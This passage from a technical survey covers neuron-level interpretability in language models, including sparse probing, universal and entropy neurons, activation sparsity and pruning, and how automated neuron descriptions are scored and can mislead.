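1. Collect passages in several languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and label each as French or not French.
2. Run the model on every passage and average each MLP neuron's activation over the passage's tokens.
3. Discard the neurons whose averages differ least between French and other passages.
4. Choose the *k* remaining neurons that best predict the label. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three, so this needs a clever algorithm. For larger *k*, the researchers trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated the process.
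5. Train a classifier on those *k* neurons alone and test it on new passages.

The score combines precision (the share of passages the probe calls French that really are) with recall (the share of French passages it finds):

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a probe labels 100 passages as French, 90 of them correctly, and misses 30 other French passages, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.82.

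The score is reliable only if the comparison texts are well chosen. If a probe for politicians compares their names with random words, it may find a neuron that responds to people in general. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the random comparison tokens to affect the score.

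A property that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A model could recognise athletes with one neuron for each sport, or represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. In both cases a single neuron would score badly and a few would score well, even if each had one clear meaning.

### A neuron for French

Using probes limited to one neuron (*k* = 1), Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active on nearly all tokens in French text and few others. Similar neurons responded to US patent documents or to the programming language Go. One fired on the word "return" only when it appeared in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons help the model distinguish different uses of the same token.

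To test this, they set the French neuron to zero on every token. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction error (loss) on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model may have many neurons that do part of the same job. Setting the neuron to zero is a fair test here because its usual value outside French is close to zero.

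The neuron also fired on French names in English text, so "French text" doesn't quite describe it. Gurnee and colleagues thought it was probably monosemantic but didn't think they could prove it, because they would have had to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions. Neurons for particular languages may not last through training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed three multilingual models through pretraining and described a shift from language-specific neurons to shared ones.

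### Word pairs in early layers

"Social security" means something different from "social" and "security" separately, but a model receives it as two tokens and has to combine them to get the meaning. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that fire for one of 21 such pairs but not for other pairs that share a word with it. They found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

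The model could still identify "social security" by combining several of these neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security". Each also fires for other phrases, with activations as high as 2, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. Their activations sum to 3 for "social security" and to at most 2 for anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they tested, although none of the three could do so alone.

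Word pairs are an ideal case for superposition, because only one pair of tokens can end at each position, so two pairs never interfere. There are also far too many pairs for each to have its own neuron.

This is better evidence for superposition than the old car circuit, though it has a similar gap. Gurnee and colleagues added the three activations themselves, which shows that a later layer could recover the phrase but not that any layer does. Their supporting evidence is that a neuron that detects phrases in this way should have large input weights and a strongly negative constant, so that it activates only when several inputs are present together, and they saw this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers. Gradual growth from one pattern to related ones also doesn't easily explain the mixture of phrases, since "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no obvious connection.

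### Universal neurons

A neuron that represents something important might appear again when the model is trained from a different random start. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron in one copy, they looked for the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens.

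With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlation is likely by chance. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons within each layer, and subtracted the best correlation among these mixtures from the original best. If a neuron's best correlation is 0.8 with the original neurons and 0.2 with the mixtures, its excess is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess, averaged over the four other copies, was above 0.5.

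In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.3%. In the small version 4.2% passed, and in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters 1.3% did. Most of these neurons had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, one fired when the previous token contained a comma, and one fired in medical text. Another lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

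These percentages are low given that the copies shared an architecture and training data. However, the researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and the method can miss a feature that one copy represents with a single neuron and another splits between two.

Universal neurons also differed from the others in a way that doesn't depend on matching. Their input, before the nonlinearity, was usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of a detector for something uncommon. For the other neurons, the input's distribution over tokens was close to a Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3, which is also the shape produced by a sum of many small, unrelated influences. This suggests that specialists are a minority in GPT-2, though it doesn't prove that the other neurons lack a clear meaning.

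### Neurons that adjust the model's confidence

Some neurons are easier to understand from their outputs than from what activates them. Gurnee and colleagues found a few in GPT-2 that change the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The outputs of these entropy neurons lie mainly in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero, so they hardly favour any token directly. They change the entropy through the final normalisation step.

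Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and the model has two possible next tokens. After RMSNorm, the output matrix triples the first two coordinates to give the tokens' scores and ignores the third. An entropy neuron then writes 8 to the third coordinate:

| | Final vector | After RMSNorm | Scores | Probability of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron silent | (4, 2, 0) | (1.55, 0.77, 0) | 4.6 and 2.3 | 91% |
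| Neuron active | (4, 2, 8) | (0.76, 0.38, 1.51) | 2.3 and 1.1 | 76% |

The first token is still the most likely, but its probability is lower. The large value makes the whole vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the two coordinates that matter for the prediction. Outlier dimensions can rescale a vector in the same way.

Other neurons in GPT-2 control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which in effect turns the head on or off. Describing these neurons only by the text that activates them would miss this function, which does not obviously match any concept a person would list.

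### What became of knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues reported that some neurons in BERT's MLP layers, which they called knowledge neurons, store facts. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, rather than one or two, to correct or delete a fact. They describe facts as reaching the output through several interpretable paths, so blocking one may leave others open.

A weaker version of the idea, in which a neuron stands for a subject and contributes to many facts about it, has more support. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) cites earlier work that found neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo-7B whose outputs strongly promote words related to one concept. Removing these neurons made the models worse at producing knowledge about that concept.

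Concept neurons are unusual. Avrahamy and colleagues calculated how strongly each neuron's output vector raises or lowers the score of every word in the vocabulary, then took the kurtosis of those numbers, which is high if the neuron strongly affects a few words and barely affects the rest. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 and 95% in OLMo. For more ordinary neurons, they developed a method that splits the weights into several directions, each linked to its own group of words.

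### How often ReLU neurons fire

A specialist neuron should be inactive on most tokens. In a transformer with ReLU neurons, researchers can check this by counting the neurons that output zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured this in T5, a language model from Google. Before training, about half of T5's neurons were active on each token, because random weights make a neuron's input as likely to be positive as negative. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer. The share ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12% in the densest.

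In T5's first layer, about 93.5% of neurons were active on less than 10% of tokens, but every neuron was active at least occasionally, so activity wasn't confined to the same few neurons. Wider models used a smaller percentage of their neurons on each token but a larger number.

Neurons come to fire sparsely even when training gives them nothing in particular to detect. When Li and colleagues trained image transformers on images with random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Replacing the images with random pixels gave the same result. They then supplied an endless stream of new random images with random labels, so the network had nothing to learn or memorise. Some middle layers now had 10–20% of their neurons active, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

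They suspect that the sparsity comes from the way training works, at least in its early stages. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of each activation *a*ⱼ times an output vector *v*ⱼ, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target *y*. The effect on the loss of slightly raising an active neuron's activation *a*ᵢ is

> *v*ᵢ · (*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … − *y*)

At the start of training, the output vectors are random and unrelated to one another or to the target, so every term averages to zero except *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ), which is positive. Raising the activation therefore increases the loss on average, so training lowers the activation. An untrained neuron adds noise, and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to add less. The proof applies only at the start, because the output vectors soon come to depend on the targets.

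### Dead neurons and token detectors

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired across over 20 million tokens of varied text. Nearly all of these dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Some may fire only on rare inputs, since a neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens would most likely look dead in this test.

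Many of the neurons in those layers that did fire were extremely specific. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Each typically responded to versions of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

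More than 80% of these detectors suppressed the tokens that triggered them. For example, the "weather" neuron suppressed "weather" and promoted words that might come next, such as "patterns" and "conditions". This makes sense because the residual stream at each position starts by representing the current token and has to end up predicting the next one.

Other neurons fired according to position in the text, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons each fired only at certain positions, staggered so that together they covered every position. Larger models relied less on this arrangement.

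Voita and colleagues explain the dead neurons by saying that a large model has more neurons in its early layers than it needs, because those layers mostly handle simple patterns such as individual words. This is hard to reconcile with the "social security" neurons, which also came from early layers and which Gurnee and colleagues attributed to a shortage of neurons. The two accounts could both be right, since the models differ in size and nonlinearity and there are many more word pairs than words. Alternatively, OPT may have been short of neurons but unable to use the dead ones. A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative receives no gradient, so training can't revive it directly.

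The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no dead neurons, and its neurons, unlike those in the other OPT models, weren't specific to a few tokens. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP layer, while the others apply it before. Even a change as small as where LayerNorm is applied can evidently affect how specialised neurons look.

### Sparsity without zeros

Counting zero activations doesn't work as a way to measure how often neurons fire in most current models. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies a linear input by the Swish of its gate input. Swish approaches zero for very negative numbers without reaching it, so the neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero.

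A neuron can also have a large activation when its gate is nearly shut. If the gate's value is −5, Swish gives about −0.03. A linear input of 30 then produces an activation of about −1, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.37 from a neuron with a gate value of 1 and a linear input of 0.5. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) shows that this matters in practice. When the researchers removed 85% of the activations in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, choosing which to remove by the linear input gave accuracy 9.8 percentage points higher than choosing by the gate.

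Switching to ReLU can bring the zeros back. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a model trained with the smooth function and then fine-tuned with ReLU had 80% zeros, but performed worse than competing models. Randomly alternating between the two functions during training avoided most of this drop in performance.

Researchers studying unmodified models have to define sparsity by how many activations they can remove without much harm. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the largest activations until they account for a chosen share of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. For the activations 6, −3, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the absolute values add up to 10. Keeping 90% means keeping 6 and −3, which makes the layer 60% sparse because three of the five activations become zero. They then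 measure a model's critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which it retains 99% of its accuracy.

In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size. It also varied a good deal between tasks, so the number of neurons that matter in a model depends on the task, as well as on how much loss of performance one is willing to accept.

### Removing the weakest neurons

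Goodfire's removal test was part of its November 2026 argument for studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such models, each MLP layer consists of many small groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

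This is impressive for a method that uses only the size of each activation and ignores what the neuron does. Still, 2.9% isn't negligible, since it is more than the about 2.4% that Shazeer gained by switching from ReLU to SwiGLU neurons.

The test also kept every neuron in the shared expert. inneratom-ai, who replied later that month, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. That figure fits a shared expert with 512 neurons in each layer, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) is 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together is more efficient, and keeping 12% of them then limits the increase in loss to 2.9%.

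The reply's comparison of 23 open models, mentioned earlier, used the same 2.9% limit. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they have no router and use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed fell with size while the number rose. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest:

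| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Li and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they widened T5, so it isn't peculiar to gated neurons. Whether larger models count as sparser depends on whether one cares about the share or the number. The share matters to an engineer who wants to skip unnecessary arithmetic. For someone trying to explain a prediction, the number matters more, and 286,000 neurons per token is far too many to read. (Tracing only the neurons that affect one particular output gives much shorter lists.)

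### What sparse firing shows about meaning

The largest Gemma 3 model needs roughly a fifth of its neurons on each token, so its average neuron is needed on roughly a fifth of all tokens. No narrow concept comes up that often. A neuron that mattered only for Colorado, for example, would matter on a tiny fraction of tokens. The average neuron must therefore have a broad role, have several narrow ones, or make many small contributions that matter only in combination. However, a minority of very active neurons can raise the average. In T5, a few neurons fired on about half of all tokens, while most fired on less than a tenth.

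In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee applied sparse probing to mixture-of-experts models and found that neurons in these models were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, especially when the router used fewer experts per token. Part of the reason may be that the router has already sorted the text. If an expert receives only computer code, its neurons will seem to specialise in code. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

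Sparse firing also doesn't distinguish specialists from superposition, because both require it. A neuron for French doesn't fire on English text, and the "social security" neurons can be shared among phrases only because most phrases don't activate them. Plaut and McClelland made the same point about the brain. Sparsity can even arise without meaningful categories to learn, as it did in the image networks that Li and colleagues trained on random labels.

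Sparse firing makes neurons easier to study. If the weak activations hardly matter, researchers can concentrate on explaining the strong ones, which is how Tigges and colleagues use their result. People or models must then describe the strong activations to test whether they have one meaning, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

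## How interpretability of a unit is measured

Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main role depends on who judges the roles and which activations they look at. The oldest method is to ask a person what a unit's strongest examples have in common. This is quick and, unlike Network Dissection, needs no list of concepts. But in 2013, the strongest examples for random directions also appeared to have something in common, and the method ignores nearly all the inputs that activate the unit less strongly.

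### A rubric for the whole range

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to cover the weaker activations too. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. For each unit, they divided the range between zero and its strongest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored the examples without knowing whether each unit was a neuron or a latent. The rubric ran from 0 to 14, with points for confidence in a description, how well the description fitted the activations and the unit's effect on the next token, and how specific the description was.

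Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval for a latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

The gap is large, but a score of 0 is hard to interpret. One neuron in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Each is easy to describe, but the rubric assesses a single hypothesis, so a neuron with four clear meanings could get the same score as a neuron with none. The result also depends on one person's judgement of one very small model. In a deeper model, a unit's effect on the next token would be harder to score because later layers can change it.

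### Predicting activations from a description

No one could score hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Five months before the rubric, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had automated the process at OpenAI. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of excerpts and record the neuron's activation on every token.
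2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the strongest activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only this description and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations, *s*, and the real ones, *a*.

The score is the ordinary correlation coefficient, where *s̄* and *ā* are averages over the tokens:

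> *r* = Σ(*s* − *s̄*)(*a* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*s* − *s̄*)² × Σ(*a* − *ā*)²]

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, illustrate a similar procedure with a neuron for due dates and deadlines and the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st", which their model splits into eight tokens. With invented activations, the calculation might look like this:

| | Sub | missions | are | due | September | (space) | 1 | st |
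|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Predicted from "names of months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, and the activations predicted from the description "deadlines" average 3. The products of their deviations from these averages sum to 39, and the squared deviations sum to 40 for the real activations and 54 for the predictions. The score is the correlation between the two sets, 39/√(40 × 54), or 0.84. The description "names of months" scores 0.29.

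A real score is calculated over many excerpts. Most neurons rarely fire on random text, so Bills and colleagues often mixed random excerpts with some that activated the neuron strongly. The random excerpts make part of the test easy. If we add eight tokens on which the neuron does not fire, and the predictions from both descriptions are correctly zero, the score for "names of months" rises from 0.29 to 0.37 even though the description is no better.

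Even so, most of the scores were low. Choi and colleagues give the average as 0.151. OpenAI's announcement reports that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

The team also searched for directions that would score better than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better and repeated the process (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average and the neurons 0.147. This shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe. But the search optimised the directions for the score, so the comparison is little evidence of whether the model uses them.

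A correlation also doesn't measure whether the errors in a description matter to the model. Bills and colleagues proposed a more direct score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

> 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect description scores 1, and one that is no better than a constant scores 0. Calculating this score took a lot of compute, so correlations were mostly used instead.

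In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a clearer prompt would improve the descriptions. With GPT-3.5 writing them, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.124. Five of them also rated GPT-4's descriptions of relatively interpretable neurons at about 4.4 out of 5, though descriptions of such neurons averaged only about 0.23 in simulation. The raters could see the neuron's activations, and recognising that a description fits a pattern is much easier than reconstructing the pattern from the description.

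### Precision, recall and detection

A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured precision and recall for 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fitted each description and checked whether the neuron fired on them. To measure recall, they found text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered it. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired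 for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday.

A poor description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong. But if 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", a test with five random excerpts has only about a 0.5% chance of including one.

Among these neurons, simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall. This is limited evidence against simulation scores, because the neurons all scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range are often weak. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, even if it was too small to affect the model.

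Huang and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers by swapping a neuron's activation between prompts, such as two versions of "The year after … is" with different years. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. However, many neurons may carry a concept together, in which case changing one would have little effect even if its description were correct.

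Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed cheaper tests. In detection scoring, a language model is given a description and predicts which excerpts activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the activating tokens. A description that identifies the right word but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Both tests cost less than a fifth as much as simulation. Human ratings of descriptions of 81 latents had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

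These tests typically use equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, which can make a description look far more precise than it is in practice. Suppose a description matches 90% of activating excerpts and 5% of non-activating ones. In a balanced test, about 95% of the excerpts it matches activate the unit. If the unit is active in only one excerpt in 1,000, less than 2% of them do.

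Some units are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. One latent made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of the input, and its detection score was only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score, which measures how well a description fits the text the model writes when they alter the latent. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

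### Testing people on images

In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues measured interpretability without written descriptions. They showed people some images that strongly activated a unit and others that activated it very little, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks and concluded that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

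This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's finding that modern changes to that network made its last layer almost entirely readable. Differences in the layers or architectures compared could explain the conflict. The test is also lenient in that a unit that responds to both cats and cars can pass. If its example images include both, people will correctly choose a new image of either.

In 2024, an automated version of the test replaced the human participants with a measure of how similar two images look to people. Zimmermann's team applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The measure may underrate units that respond to abstract categories, because the images that activate them needn't look alike.

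Paying human raters is still practical if researchers choose the images carefully. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, designed a study with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, for about $2.20 per description. The study uses importance sampling, which selects the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. Oikarinen expected the resulting correlations to be off by 20–25%, an error small enough for comparing networks but too large for ranking similar neurons.

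### Better describers

Low scores in 2023 could mean that neurons had no simple meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find one. Choi and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose strongest examples included Russian and Italian text, a software bug report and a legal notice in capitals. Five descriptions based on such examples scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The worst mentioned technical information and official documentation, while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB". A researcher with only one of the low-scoring descriptions would probably have called the neuron uninterpretable.

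Choi and colleagues generated 25 descriptions for each sign of each of the model's 458,752 neurons and kept the best. In a test on 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by an expert who spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) can give a neuron several descriptions instead of one. One language-model agent lists everything that the examples that activate the neuron most strongly might have in common. Others split this list into simple conditions and group the similar ones. Another agent rewrites each group's description several times, using the neuron's activations as feedback. The average score was between 0.39 and 0.52 in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and between 0.55 and 0.66 in Gemma 2 2B. The rewriting contributed 0.05 to 0.10 of this.

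This system scores each description against its own group of examples, so a high score isn't evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. The Llama neurons had about five groups each, and the Gemma neurons had about 2.5. Those numbers depend partly on how finely the agents split the conditions, so a neuron for "Colorado" could have separate groups for skiing, politics and sport.

### When good scores mislead

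Several of these methods rely on a unit's strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations were specific but often failed on weaker ones, while descriptions based on the whole range could be too vague to be useful. Choi and colleagues, who used the strongest examples, later found "bible" neurons that were active in text unrelated to the Bible.

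The choice of text can change a neuron's apparent meaning. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, in which the sentences that activated a neuron most seemed to share one theme in one data set and a different theme in another. Suppose a neuron responds to both formality and numbers. In a collection of legal documents, nearly everything is formal, so the top examples will stand out for their numbers. They will stand out for their formality in a collection of recipes, where nearly everything has numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the same effect with combinations of neurons, so using other directions doesn't avoid it. Shone and Dunlap list the illusion among the observations that led researchers away from neurons.

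A good score doesn't show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many cases, especially with larger models, the latents from the random copies had fuzzing scores close to those of latents from the trained models. When the researchers fed random noise into a trained model, so that a word no longer had a consistent input vector, the scores fell to about chance.

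The likely reason is that even a random network tends to give the same word similar vectors each time, so a latent can easily detect a particular word. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

> *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *i*. A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. So the random models' latents were interpretable, but mostly as detectors of one or a few words.

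These results are about latents, and neurons in random networks might well score worse. Bricken and colleagues did find a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model. Anyone who reports a high score should still include the score for a random network, because otherwise we can't tell how much of the structure came from training.

Repeated words cause a related problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (April 2026) compared how much the sets of active neurons overlap between inputs that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. In nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for two words with one meaning.

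A neuron may seem polysemantic because it responds to a single word that has several meanings. In one study, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs for neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic shared a word, such as "bank" in texts about rivers and loans. This figure overstates how common the problem is in ordinary text, because the researchers chose words with several meanings. Correcting for shared words reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, though the researchers regard this as a lower bound.

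The same confusion can produce a misleading label. An automated method described one GPT-2 latent as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". But the latent was active on 47.5% of inputs and responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell".

### Why the scores rose

Choi and colleagues' average of 0.61 is 0.46 higher than the 2023 average for GPT-2 XL, but they had fine-tuned the model that predicted activations. When they rescored the same descriptions with an ordinary Llama model and the 2023 method of prediction, the average fell to 0.38, so about half the increase came from the predictor. The fine-tuned model may have been better at the task, though Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could also teach it patterns that people wouldn't recognise in the descriptions.

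The remaining 0.23 comes from several changes, including better descriptions, separate treatment of positive and negative activations, and a different model and text. The newer model's larger size probably isn't the reason, since scores in 2023 fell sharply as the models being described got larger. Better describers helped, but the expert's descriptions scored 0.34 with the same ordinary predictor, so the new descriptions were only slightly better than a person's.

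The range of activations can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a neuron fits its description perfectly in the top four of the rubric's 11 intervals and not at all in the other seven. It would do very well on its top examples but fail in its median interval. Tigges and colleagues, whose 2026 tests of neuron descriptions include detection and simulation, concentrate on strong activations. That suits someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour. But someone who uses a neuron as an alarm must also deal with its weak activations, so it was reasonable to include them in the 2023 rubric.

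Researchers have also changed their test for interpretability. In 2023 they mostly asked whether one description covered everything that activated a neuron. Cammarata asks whether a pole has one main role, Liu and colleagues allow several descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap's neuron for "John" shows how much this can matter, since the description that Choi and colleagues' system wrote for it doesn't mention John. The same neuron can therefore fail the 2023 test and pass all the others.

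I think most of the gap between a median of 0 on the rubric and the claim that most neurons are readable comes from the change in the question being asked, but no published score separates this from the other causes. One could separate them by running the newest describers on GPT-2 XL, whose neuron descriptions and scores OpenAI has released, and scoring the new descriptions with both the old and the new methods.

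### Comparing neurons with latents

Paulo and colleagues put neurons and latents through the same tests, and the latents scored significantly higher. Sparsity alone doesn't explain this. The neurons did better when the researchers counted only the most active ones on each token, but they still scored well below the latents. This is stronger evidence for latents than the rubric, though a fair comparison would have to keep more things equal:

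| What to hold fixed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model, layer and text | Scores vary between layers, and apparent meanings change with the data |
| Describer, predictor and number of attempts | The best of 25 descriptions will usually beat a single one |
| Number of meanings allowed | Five narrow descriptions can hide the fact that a unit is polysemantic |
| Treatment of signs | A latent is never negative, so each pole of a gated neuron should count separately |
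| Range of activations | Units often look cleaner when strongly active |
| Non-activating examples | Random text is too easy, so some examples should resemble the activating ones |
| Choice of units | A random latent may almost never fire, so researchers should also sample units by how often they matter |
| Share of the model's behaviour covered | Readable units are less useful if they leave much of the computation out |

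The hardest condition to meet when comparing latents with neurons is that both sets preserve the model's predictions equally well. The 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied recovered 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, while the layer's own neurons recover all of it by definition. A fair test could remove the weakest neurons until the model's predictions were as poor as they are with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then score the remaining neurons. It should also score random directions and units from a network with random weights, to show how high a unit can score without a special role in the trained model.

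## Whether activations determine one correct set of features

Comparing neurons with latents assumes that there is a definite set of latents. If a second autoencoder, trained on the same activations, produces a different set that works equally well, then researchers have chosen one of several possible decompositions. A decomposition can fail to be unique in two ways. One activation vector may have several sparse codes in the same dictionary, where a code lists how strongly the vector uses each of the dictionary's directions. Or several dictionaries may fit all the activations equally well.

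### One dictionary, two codes

Take a plane and a dictionary of three directions:

> *d*₁ = (1, 0)  *d*₂ = (0, 1)  *d*₃ = (0.71, 0.71)

The point (2, 0) lies along *d*₁ and neither of the others, so it has only one code that uses a single direction. Codes that use two directions can be ambiguous:

> (2, 1) = 2*d*₁ + 1*d*₂ = 1*d*₁ + 1.41*d*₃

Both codes reconstruct the vector exactly with positive strengths. The one with *d*₃ has the lower L1 penalty, because its strengths add up to 2.41 instead of 3. But if the network had made this vector by adding *d*₁ and *d*₂, minimizing the penalty would select the wrong code.

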